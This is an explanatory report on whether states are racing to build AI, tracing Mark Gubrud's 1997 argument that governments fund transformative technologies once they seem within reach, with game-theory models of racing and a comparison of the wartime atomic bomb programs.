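# The AI race among states, and whether governments fund transformative technologies once they seem within reach

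## What does it mean to say that states are racing to build AI?

An AI race is a competition among states to be first to build or use more capable artificial intelligence. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that such a race is already under way. Other analysts dispute this, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "race" for quite different kinds of competition.

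The expectation that governments would compete in this way predates today's AI systems. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, considered what coming technologies would do to relations among armed states. He argued that governments doubt a transformative technology and spend little on it while it looks distant, but pay for it once it seems within reach of a few years' effort. They also compete over it, since each fears what a rival could do with it alone. This report calls this the funding argument. Gubrud made it about molecular manufacturing, putting the threshold at "say, a five-year effort", and held that advanced AI would bring much the same dangers.

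### The technologies in question

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products atom by atom with tiny machines, called assemblers, that could also copy themselves. This copying gives the technology its military importance. Gubrud supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that pace, a single one would have about a trillion descendants after ten hours if there were enough materials and energy, and a country could use them to make weapons. Nobody has come close to building an assembler, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible.

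Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can. Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that could replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle, and that need not be conscious. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who put the same term on the cover of a 2005 book, recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor uses their own definition. Most have in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. Rendall and colleagues use a higher standard, the level of the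 most competent humans.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also explain that many researchers expect it to follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better successors, which would be even better at the research. It is an open question how fast that loop would run and whether shortages of hardware or energy would slow it.

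Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For at least a decade, progress in AI has come largely from feeding more data and compute into the same broad family of methods. Compute comes from specialised chips in very large data centres, and few countries can make the chips or pay for the buildings. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that only a rich state with AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants under its control could attempt superintelligence, and it names the United States and perhaps China.

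### Three competitions under one name

An arms race is a build-up of military power in which each side responds to the other's increases. Winning means having the stronger forces at a given moment, and since the rival can always build more, the race has no fixed end. When Britain and Germany competed in battleships before 1914, there was no number of ships at which either could safely stop. An AI arms race is a competition in autonomous weapons, cyberattack and software for choosing targets. Both sides can spend heavily on these for decades and end up with about the same relative strength as when they started.

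A race to invent something is different because it can end, when one side has the technology before anyone else. For the atomic bomb, the end point was clear, since a test device either explodes or does not. People who speak of a "race to AGI" usually have this kind of race in mind, but it fits AI awkwardly because there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Two of the proposals in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* show how widely the standards vary. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky spoke of a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, while the later "coffee test" requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. A government could declare victory by one standard while its rival, using another, denied that the race was over.

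A lead is the time by which one competitor is ahead of the next, and a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. Katzke and Futerman argue that being first to superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if two conditions were met. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep up with a gradual rise by building their own systems. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could do this against a well-prepared nuclear power, which can use decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. Much of the case for hurrying depends on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

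Like an arms race, a race to spread a technology through an economy has no finishing line, in this case because there is always more of the economy left to change. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case for watching this competition. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarises his argument that great powers rise by broadly adopting general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses in many industries. On Ding's account, winning means sustaining faster growth over a long period. The Foundation for American Innovation's *from laboratory to hegemony* contrasts this with the older view that a country gets ahead by nearly monopolising innovation in a few leading industries. The disagreement has practical consequences. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American security officials are preparing for a short race to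 AGI when the real contest is over adoption and will take much longer.

These competitions overlap in practice, and they can be divided further. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in an article that Kreps and colleagues cite, count five separate races between the United States and China. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another. Gubrud predicted that a race to invent assemblers would lead to an arms race among the states that succeeded, because their factories could repeatedly double their output at little cost. The relevant evidence therefore depends on the race. A subsidy that helps hospitals adopt AI is part of the race over adoption. A crash program, in which a state spends heavily to get a technology earlier than it would otherwise arrive, is much stronger evidence of a race to invent.

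### The security dilemma

States can end up racing even if none wants to dominate the others. No authority stands above them to enforce agreements, so each looks after its own safety, often in ways that make other states less safe and lead them to respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic statement of this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In one of his examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

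The table shows the choice facing two states, A and B, which can each hold back or race. Each pair of numbers gives the value of the result to A first and then to B, with higher numbers being better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state races both because it hopes to get ahead and because it fears being the only one to hold back. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain by racing.

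Jervis found a real case of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, or if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the possibility that neither would, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

Now suppose that each state prefers restraint whenever the other restrains. It might do so because racing is dangerous even for a state that races alone: it could lose control of what it builds, or provoke a frightened rival into attacking. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has this structure, and the next table uses their numbers. (Their own table makes sense only with the column player's number first. This one keeps A's first.)

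| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both states holding back or both racing, in which neither gains by changing course alone. Jervis calls the game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, which is the more helpful name because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

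If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better for A when *p* exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed one half. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* makes holding back the better choice.

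That result is encouraging only to the extent that the 10, which is an assumption, is realistic. Jervis also gives reasons why states fail to cooperate even when restraint is everyone's first choice. A rival may misread the situation, or its trustworthy leaders may be out of office in a few years. Even voicing a suspicion can make the other side more suspicious, and so more likely to race. But he says repetition helps, because even a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

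Which table better describes AI depends on what governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. When the two are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than an uncontrollable AI, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm from losing control, the game can become one of trust, and if they expect enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Nobody has measured these beliefs in Washington or Beijing, so the model describes the conditions for a race but doesn't establish whether one is happening.

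For Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it alone held back. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain, so they ruled out waiting. Races over AI also differ in how much a state would lose by waiting. A state that expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage has strong reason to move early, while one that expects a long contest over adoption can watch its rival for a while, because it would lose some growth but could still catch up.

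### Who is doing the building

Private American companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. This complicates the argument that governments fund transformative technologies once they seem within reach. A state whose companies already spend enormous sums has less reason to pay for the work itself, and a rivalry among companies can be mistaken for one among nations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analyst who maintains that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States. Governments can still take part without building AI themselves. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024), states in most rounds competed by proxy, through companies.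 Gubrud expected industry to be heavily involved, with governments and armed forces stimulating and coordinating the effort. Private money alone therefore neither confirms nor refutes the funding argument, which has to be tested by what governments add, whether money, orders, permits, or restrictions on a rival's supply of chips.

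## What did Gubrud argue in 1997?

Mark Gubrud presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* in November 1997 at a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed assemblers in the 1980s, had co-founded the institute to promote molecular manufacturing, so Gubrud was warning people who mostly looked forward to the technology. He had worried about the subject for nearly ten years. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 essay in IEEE Spectrum, he recalls that as an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in 1988, his job was to propose arms control measures for nanotechnology.

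According to the physicist Jürgen Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Drexler had already warned of the military danger in 1986, saying that a state with assemblers could expand its forces very quickly. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep the technological lead and eventually build "active shields", automated defences made of tiny machines. Gubrud distrusted any plan that relied on staying ahead.

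Such plans were popular in Washington after the Cold War. The United States was spending nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined, and its easy victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to show what advanced weapons could do. Gubrud replied that Iraq had fewer forces, no allies and technology a generation old, so the war was no guide to a fight between equals. American industry was at most a few years ahead of its nearest rivals. He thought high cost and weak motives were the main reasons those rivals were not trying to catch up militarily, and that assemblers and advanced AI would change both.

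### From no race to an arms race

Gubrud's argument is spread over several parts of the paper. In order, it goes like this:

1. While nobody is close to building an assembler, there is no race to build one. Gubrud thought this was the situation in 1997, when the relevant chemistry, electronics and biotechnology were advancing in universities and companies all over the world.
2. If it becomes clear that assemblers lie "within reach of, say, a five-year effort", a race to develop them will probably begin.
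3. Industry takes part alongside governments and armed forces. The United States, Japan and Europe lead, and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel join in.
4. The cost rises steeply the earlier a country wants to succeed, so even the United States would have to pay a great deal to gain a few years on its closest rival.
5. Countries that can't afford a crash program arrive soon afterwards at a lower price, and several states end up with assemblers at nearly the same time.
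6. Each state still fears that a rival will get far enough ahead to disarm it. This fear is enough to drive the competition even if no state ever gets such a lead.
7. States that have assemblers can multiply their weapons at very little cost, and each one's increases lead the others to respond.

Gubrud explains the arms race at the end of this list by the fear of a rival's lead, and calls that fear "ultimately the most compelling reason" to expect one. But the same fear would also push states to develop assemblers in the first place, since a state without them could do little to stop a rival that had them.

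Gubrud thought that a serious assembler program would cost billions of dollars, and that such a large budget might be justified if governments really understood what assemblers could do. But he expected "skepticism" to prevent this spending unless there was a compelling threat, like the one that drove the early American atomic bomb project. Without a threat, researchers would have to justify their budgets with immediate payoffs, and the research would grow only as fast as the industry it created.

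So governments may not fund a technology just because it is near. Gubrud doesn't say whether a technology five years away would create the necessary threat by itself. It plausibly would once one government suspected another of having started work on it, even if that suspicion was wrong. But a technology that close could also get very little public money because every government still doubted it. This makes the funding argument harder to test, because a government that ignored a technology within reach is a clear counterexample only if it also believed that a rival was about to get it.

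Others have made much the same prediction with fewer conditions. Altmann expects that, without international rules, every technologically capable country would work on military uses of molecular manufacturing as soon as it seemed within reach. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how this might happen with robotic weapons. When a new technology promises clear military advantages and seems close, each side watches the other, guesses at what it can't see, and hurries to develop it. This account makes Gubrud's prediction more plausible but adds little independent support, because Altmann and Gubrud have worked together on arms control since at least 2004.

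### Two kinds of stability

Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to explain why the resulting confrontation would be so dangerous. One of them, arms race stability, concerns the build-up of weapons. In his version, an arms race is unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, either with more weapons or with a new generation of them. It is stable if rivals will match any increase and small differences in strength don't matter much, because then a state gains little by surging.

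Crisis stability concerns what happens once a confrontation has begun. A crisis is unstable if the side that first mobilises, sends forces forward, seizes territory or attacks gains an advantage in the fighting that follows. It is stable if the other side's response can cancel that advantage.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had defined arms race stability slightly differently in 1985. As Altmann and Sauer quote it, a deployment is destabilising if the other side is likely to respond and the first side is then likely to go higher still. Gubrud's definition is narrower, because it counts a race as unstable only when speed matters. If two states matched each other ship for ship for twenty years, the race would be unstable by the Office's definition, since each purchase causes the next, but it could be quite stable by Gubrud's, since neither state gains anything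 by building faster.

The two kinds of stability affect each other. Altmann and Sauer give the example of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The nuclear arms race produced these missiles, which greatly increased fears of a first strike, so governments felt pressure to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads landed. Fear of a first strike also fed the arms race by encouraging states to put missiles on submarines.

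Gubrud drew his warning from the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When long-range missiles arrived at the end of the 1950s, military planners had to assume that their bombers might have only minutes to take off. Gubrud thought this was why medium-range missiles in Cuba seemed worth a direct confrontation. Nuclear deterrence later became more stable, as most people came to accept that neither side could win by striking first.

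Gubrud thought assemblers could undo this. They might dig deep shelters for a whole population within days, build almost any number of interceptors, and produce insect-sized devices that could creep into an enemy's missile bases and disable the weapons. A nuclear power that had fallen behind could protect itself for a while by building more warheads and hiding them better. States had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he could easily imagine assemblers producing millions.

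Gubrud's clearest case of crisis instability is in the oceans and in orbit, where no border separates rival forces. As each side adds weapons, the average distance between a weapon and the nearest enemy weapon shrinks, and so does the time needed to strike. An attacker can order all its weapons to fire at the same moment. The victim can program its weapons to fire back, but the warning can't travel between them faster than light and in practice would be slower. The attacker's advantage therefore grows as the build-up continues. Submarines would no longer be a safe reserve, because tiny sensors throughout the seas would expose them. Gubrud conceded that the prospect of nuclear retaliation ought to deter anyone from starting such a war, but doubted that leaders would stay calm enough for deterrence to work.

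### What an hour's delay would cost

When machines can copy themselves, a side that starts late can be heavily outnumbered. If the number of machines doubles every *T* hours and a rival with the same technology starts *d* hours late, the early side has 2^(*d*/*T*) times as many. At Gubrud's pace of one copy every fifteen minutes, a rival that starts an hour late is four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to 1. A half-hour delay gives a ratio of 4 to 1, and Gubrud thought that "even a few-to-one imbalance" might guarantee the success of a surprise attack.

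The imbalance is temporary, because the copying stops when materials or energy run out. Suppose that each side can support about a trillion assemblers, the number it reaches after ten hours. When the early side reaches that limit, its rival has one-sixteenth as many but is still doubling. Fifteen minutes later the ratio is 8 to 1, and after an hour the two sides are level. A government that knows it will lose a large advantage within that hour has a strong reason to attack before then, and its rival can work this out too. An unstable arms race could therefore become a crisis within hours. Gubrud saw this danger, writing that a state that had started in secret might "feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it".

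Altmann calls this "early-advantage instability" and lists it as a third kind of instability, while Gubrud treats it as an extreme case of arms race instability. Altmann's label is useful because it names the problem, which is that a state's start date can matter more than its spending.

This argument depends on the doubling time of fifteen minutes. Gubrud expected early assemblers to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. He also pointed out that any fully automated production system could in principle copy itself by building the parts for another factory, but that ordinary manufacturing would take far longer. He gave no figure for factories, so all the doubling times in the table below, except his fifteen minutes, are only illustrations.

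| Time to double | Advantage over a rival that starts an hour late | Advantage over a rival that starts a month late | Delay that produces 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | The early side reached its limit weeks ago | 1 hour |
| 1 week | 1.004 to 1 | About 20 to 1 | 4 weeks |
| 1 month | 1.001 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 months |
| 1 year | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 4 years |

If automated factories double once a year, a government that takes a month to notice a rival's build-up and respond falls only about 6 percent behind. It has time to check its intelligence, consult its allies and negotiate. A state that did nothing for four years would still be in serious trouble, but this is an ordinary danger in an arms race, and governments have some experience of it. Slow factories could also eventually fill the oceans with weapons, so Gubrud's argument about first strikes might still apply,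 but only after states had had years to see the problem coming.

### Why he included artificial intelligence

Gubrud turned to AI late in the paper. He thought information technology alone might create "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers proved unworkable. His reason was that people, more than materials or machinery, limit industrial production and military operations. During the Cold War, weapons engineers got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, however much they feared the enemy, and populations resisted the burden of wars and arms races. If machines could do all of this work, a government would have an arms industry and an army that it could order into action "without delay or resistance".

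He also expected such machines to surpass people almost as soon as they equalled them. They wouldn't get distracted or need breaks, and they would have direct access to databases, fast calculation and robotic test benches. A person needs about twenty years of education, while a government could copy a trained machine as fast as it could manufacture the hardware. Signals also travel about a million times faster in electronic circuits than in neurons. Gubrud relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolation that computers would match human brains for the same cost within a few decades.

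In this context, Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" for machines that could replace a human mind in industry or war. His full definition of advanced artificial general intelligence also required the machines to rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", and to acquire general knowledge and reason with it.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gubrud's definition with many later ones, including OpenAI's, which refers to systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Both definitions concern what a machine can do, but only Gubrud's mentions war. His is also demanding, because a system that could write software and prove theorems but couldn't run a mine would not meet it. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI was here. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating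 Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

Other people popularized the term. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) states that Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss coined the term that year, but Gubrud had used it five years earlier, and nobody seems to have found an earlier use. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) acknowledges Gubrud's earlier use and credits the book and a series of conferences that began in 2006 with making the term popular.

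Gubrud's sentence about a five-year effort refers to assemblers. In his pages on AI, he doesn't say when governments would start to pay for AGI, what it would cost, or how long a lead would last. He says only that "most of the points" he had made about molecular manufacturing also follow from advanced AI. Applying the funding argument to AGI relies on that general remark. This is reasonable, because a government's motives for wanting assemblers would also be motives for wanting a machine that could replace its engineers and soldiers. But his detailed reasons for including AI concern what a state could do once it had the technology, so they help little in predicting what states would do before then.

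### How much of the argument survives without assemblers

Gubrud's prediction about when a race would start is the least developed part of his case. He offers five years as a round number, without examples of governments that began to spend when a technology was about that far off, and the atomic bomb is the only crash program he mentions. He also assumes that governments could tell when a technology was five years away. Experts might disagree about whether it was five years away or thirty, and a government would have to choose whom to believe.

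His claim about cost is also an assumption, which he qualifies with "probably", and he doesn't estimate how steeply the cost would rise. If the claim is correct, a country that waits while general science and industry advance will find the remaining work cheaper, so a leader that spends far more may gain only a few years. This reasoning doesn't require machines that copy themselves and could apply to any technology that gets easier as the fields around it improve. It would fail if the leader could keep its crucial knowledge secret or deny others the equipment.

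A state will fear a rival's lead if it believes the technology might bring a decisive advantage, whether or not the technology involves self-copying machines. Gubrud thought that no state was likely to get such an advantage, but this is in tension with his arithmetic. If the first country to build assemblers were two years ahead, and its assemblers copied themselves every fifteen minutes, it could turn all its available materials into weapons long before any other country had a working assembler.

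Gubrud expected the leading state not to win, mostly because of politics and nuclear weapons. He argued that nuclear arsenals would still deter an attack until the new technology was highly refined, and he doubted that politicians would dare to test that deterrent. Democratic leaders would also balk at starting an unprovoked war against a large country. These points are sensible, but they would do little to reassure a government whose undemocratic rival was ahead. Gubrud admitted that a state with a sufficient lead might be able to disarm all the others, perhaps with few casualties. By his own account, then, such a government's fear is a rational response to a small chance of a terrible outcome.

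The later parts of the argument depend much more on how fast the machines can copy themselves. Cheap weapons in enormous numbers require factories that need almost no human labour, which advanced AI might provide. The pressure to begin within hours requires something close to assemblers. Copying AI software takes very little time, but each copy needs chips and electricity, and weapons still need steel, explosives and somewhere to assemble them. If AI has to work through ordinary factories, most of what Gubrud argued about an arms race still applies, but most of the hair-trigger instability he predicted does not.

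AI could also restore the urgency by improving itself, an idea Gubrud took from the writer Vernor Vinge. Shulman (2011) used this possibility to argue, without relying on nanotechnology, that if a lead in AI can become an overwhelming military advantage, states have an incentive to pursue even very dangerous research in the hope of getting ahead. A few months might matter as much in AI as an hour does with assemblers, but only if the gains in intelligence come quickly and a government can turn them into military power without first building many factories.

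Gubrud knew of the worry that such machines would escape human control. He thought it "even more frightening" that they might be committed to warfare and divided against each other, with humanity caught in the crossfire. The worst case he considered was assemblers and advanced AI arriving together, because AI would speed up the design of assemblers and assemblers would build much larger computers. He preferred assemblers to come early, so that people would have time to get used to self-copying factories before AI sped everything up.

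### What he wanted governments to do

Gubrud worried most about the quantity of weapons that could be built, so he wanted states to promise not to produce them or prepare facilities to produce them. He thought states could verify this promise if they let treaty partners set up monitoring on their territory. The proposal suits automated industry fairly well because large factories are hard to hide. Slow doubling would also give inspectors months to act after finding a violation, whereas with mature assemblers they might have less than a day.

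The Foresight Institute rejected this kind of approach in 2000. Altmann reports that the institute, in its guidelines on self-copying machines, warned that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. He answers that no arms treaty has ever had perfect verification. Governments compare the danger of undetected cheating with the danger of having no limits. That is the right comparison, but fast copying weakens the case for a treaty, because a single hidden assembler might be enough to start a build-up.

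Gubrud's most urgent proposals concerned space and nuclear weapons. He called for a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted states to settle who owned the resources of the oceans and outer space before anyone could exploit them. Finally, he wanted states to complete nuclear disarmament. He acknowledged that this conflicted with his argument that nuclear weapons might restrain a state with a lead in nanotechnology, but he judged the existing danger of nuclear war to be worse.

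Gubrud argued that separate armed forces could not keep countries safe in the long run, and called for an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Petersen and Egan, in *Small Security*, a 2002 paper from the US National Defense University, quoted this conclusion and stressed that he was not asking for a world government. Their reading is fair, because he feared that a world government could become a tyranny and wanted countries to keep their own local laws. But countries would still have to give up the right to defend themselves independently, which is a lot to ask of a major power.

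Gubrud thought controls would be easiest to agree on in peacetime, but he acknowledged that arms control has no natural supporters except a public that is afraid of war, and in peacetime the public isn't afraid. He thought any weak agreement would probably collapse in the first serious crisis. He proposed limits only on the weapons that AI might lead to, not on developing AI itself.

His later work concentrated on one such limit, a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. He first thought of it in 1988. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argued that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. By 2016 he believed that an arms race in such weapons had begun, with the United States leading. By then he and Altmann had also suggested using cryptographic records to prove that a human had authorised each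 attack. He described the ban as probably an essential step but not a complete solution, because the fundamental problem was conflict itself.

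## Have governments funded such technologies once they seemed within reach?

Governments have sometimes funded such technologies once they seemed within reach, though rarely for that reason alone. The atomic bomb best fits the funding argument. Several governments considered it within a few years of each other, with much the same knowledge of physics, and made different decisions.

### From a pound of uranium to two billion dollars

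In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb might need surprisingly little uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion. Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235, the lighter isotope that makes up the rest. Each nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump most of the neutrons escape, but above a critical size enough of them hit other nuclei for the reaction to grow explosively. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams and thought that one kilogram would make a suitable bomb.

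They greatly underestimated the critical mass, which made the bomb look much closer than it was. Their figure for how readily neutrons split the nuclei was about three times too high. The critical radius is inversely proportional to that figure, and mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so their estimate was too small by a factor of about 3³, or 27.

*The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* also gave the British government reasons to hurry. Frisch and Peierls had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb, but they suspected it might be, because all the relevant theory was in print. They argued that no shelter would protect a city, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a British one. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. Gubrud later built his argument on a very similar fear.

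The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who led a government committee on the science of air warfare, and he had the physicist George Thomson set up a group to investigate. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that Frisch and Peierls couldn't join because they were refugees, so Thomson took them on as consultants. The group, code-named the MAUD Committee (1941), began with "more skepticism than belief", but by the summer of 1941 its members were convinced. They expected a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 to equal 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They wanted to go on even if the war ended sooner, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" of such power.

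American spending had barely begun. A report to President Roosevelt in November 1939 had mentioned the possibility of a bomb, and the first funding that followed was $6,000 for materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The British findings changed this. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, received a draft of the British report in July 1941, just after a disappointing review by American scientists. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* explains that the British scientists had high standing in Washington and had drawn up an actual production plan. They also reminded the Americans that German scientists had discovered fission almost three years earlier.

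Roosevelt committed himself in stages. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," concludes the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. The department's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a meeting on October 9, 1941, when he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. In November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved the next steps in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. In March he sent Bush a note that Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, treats as authorising an Army-led project to build weapons. He approved full-scale production in June. In December he approved a report that itemised $500 million in costs,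 and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion.

So the government committed large sums after scientists it trusted had said a bomb was about two years away and the country had gone to war. It also relied on cost estimates that were far too low. At the wartime exchange rate, £5 million was about $20 million, or one percent of the final American bill (which also covered plutonium and several competing ways of separating uranium). Nobody can know whether Roosevelt would have agreed in 1941 to spend $2 billion.

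According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. Its urgency came mainly from a mistaken fear of Germany. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program would not succeed. The Americans took longer to be sure, but they carried on after Germany surrendered and used the bombs on Japan. Fear of a rival may therefore be necessary only to start such a program.

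The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a second example from the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles and pressed for a crash effort to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of such Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. In both cases, a belief about the rival was enough to secure funding, and the facts became known only later.

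### Why Germany stopped and the Soviet Union sped up

German Army Ordnance began its own uranium research in September 1939. Gottstein (2016) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that Werner Heisenberg, the program's best-known physicist, found a bomb possible in principle but only with enormous industrial spending over many years. The army reviewed the work in the winter of 1941–42 and, according to the historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, decided that Germany couldn't make atomic bombs in time to influence the war. It then handed the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and asked for modest funds, which he received. The meeting only confirmed the project's already low priority, according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, though accounts often treat it as the moment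 of decision.

Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years. That same month, Roosevelt's advisers predicted one by early 1944, less than two years away. The German estimate was closer. The United States, which was much richer than Germany and whose factories were not being bombed, tested the first bomb in July 1945, a little over three years later.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the funding argument. Experts told German officials that the technology was three to four years away, within Gubrud's five, yet the government declined to fund it. A fixed number of years is probably the wrong threshold, because a technology four years away may seem close in peacetime but useless in a war that will be over in two. German officials needed weapons before the war was decided, and they needed the metal and workers for tanks and aircraft.

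The Germans also felt no threat from a rival bomb. Their physicists thought they were ahead, and the news of Hiroshima astonished the ten the British were holding at Farm Hall, near Cambridge. In that respect, Germany supports the more careful version of the argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, that scepticism prevails unless there is a compelling threat.

Historians still argue about how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Gottstein says that Heisenberg never calculated a precise critical mass and was relieved to be spared a choice between building the bomb and refusing an order. Some historians suspect the scientists of deliberately avoiding success, while others think they did their best with little backing. Much of the testimony comes from the physicists themselves after the war, when they had reason to present their failure favorably. Whether a technology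 seems within reach to a government depends partly on who briefs its leaders. Whatever their motives, the men who briefed Speer offered him little hope of a bomb, while Roosevelt heard about it from someone who wanted to build it.

Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the Allied atomic bomb effort from British discussions of the MAUD Committee's report. Stalin authorised a small program during the war, but expanded it enormously only after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, he placed it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his security chief. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the project employed at least 330,000 people, most of them in uranium mining, while the country was still rebuilding its cities.

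| Government | What its advisers expected | What it believed about rivals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1941 | Material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | Germany might be ahead | Started a project, later joined the American one |
| United States, 1942 | A bomb by early 1944 | Germany might be ahead | Crash program costing over $2 billion |
| Germany, 1942 | A bomb in three to four years | No rival was close | Small reactor project |
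| Soviet Union, 1945 | No doubt that a bomb would work | The United States had used two | Crash program, first test in 1949 |

The Soviet decision is the clearest example of a government funding a technology because a rival had got ahead. It is weaker evidence about technologies that only seem within reach, because by August 1945 the United States had shown that an atomic bomb worked, and Soviet spies had obtained much of the American design.

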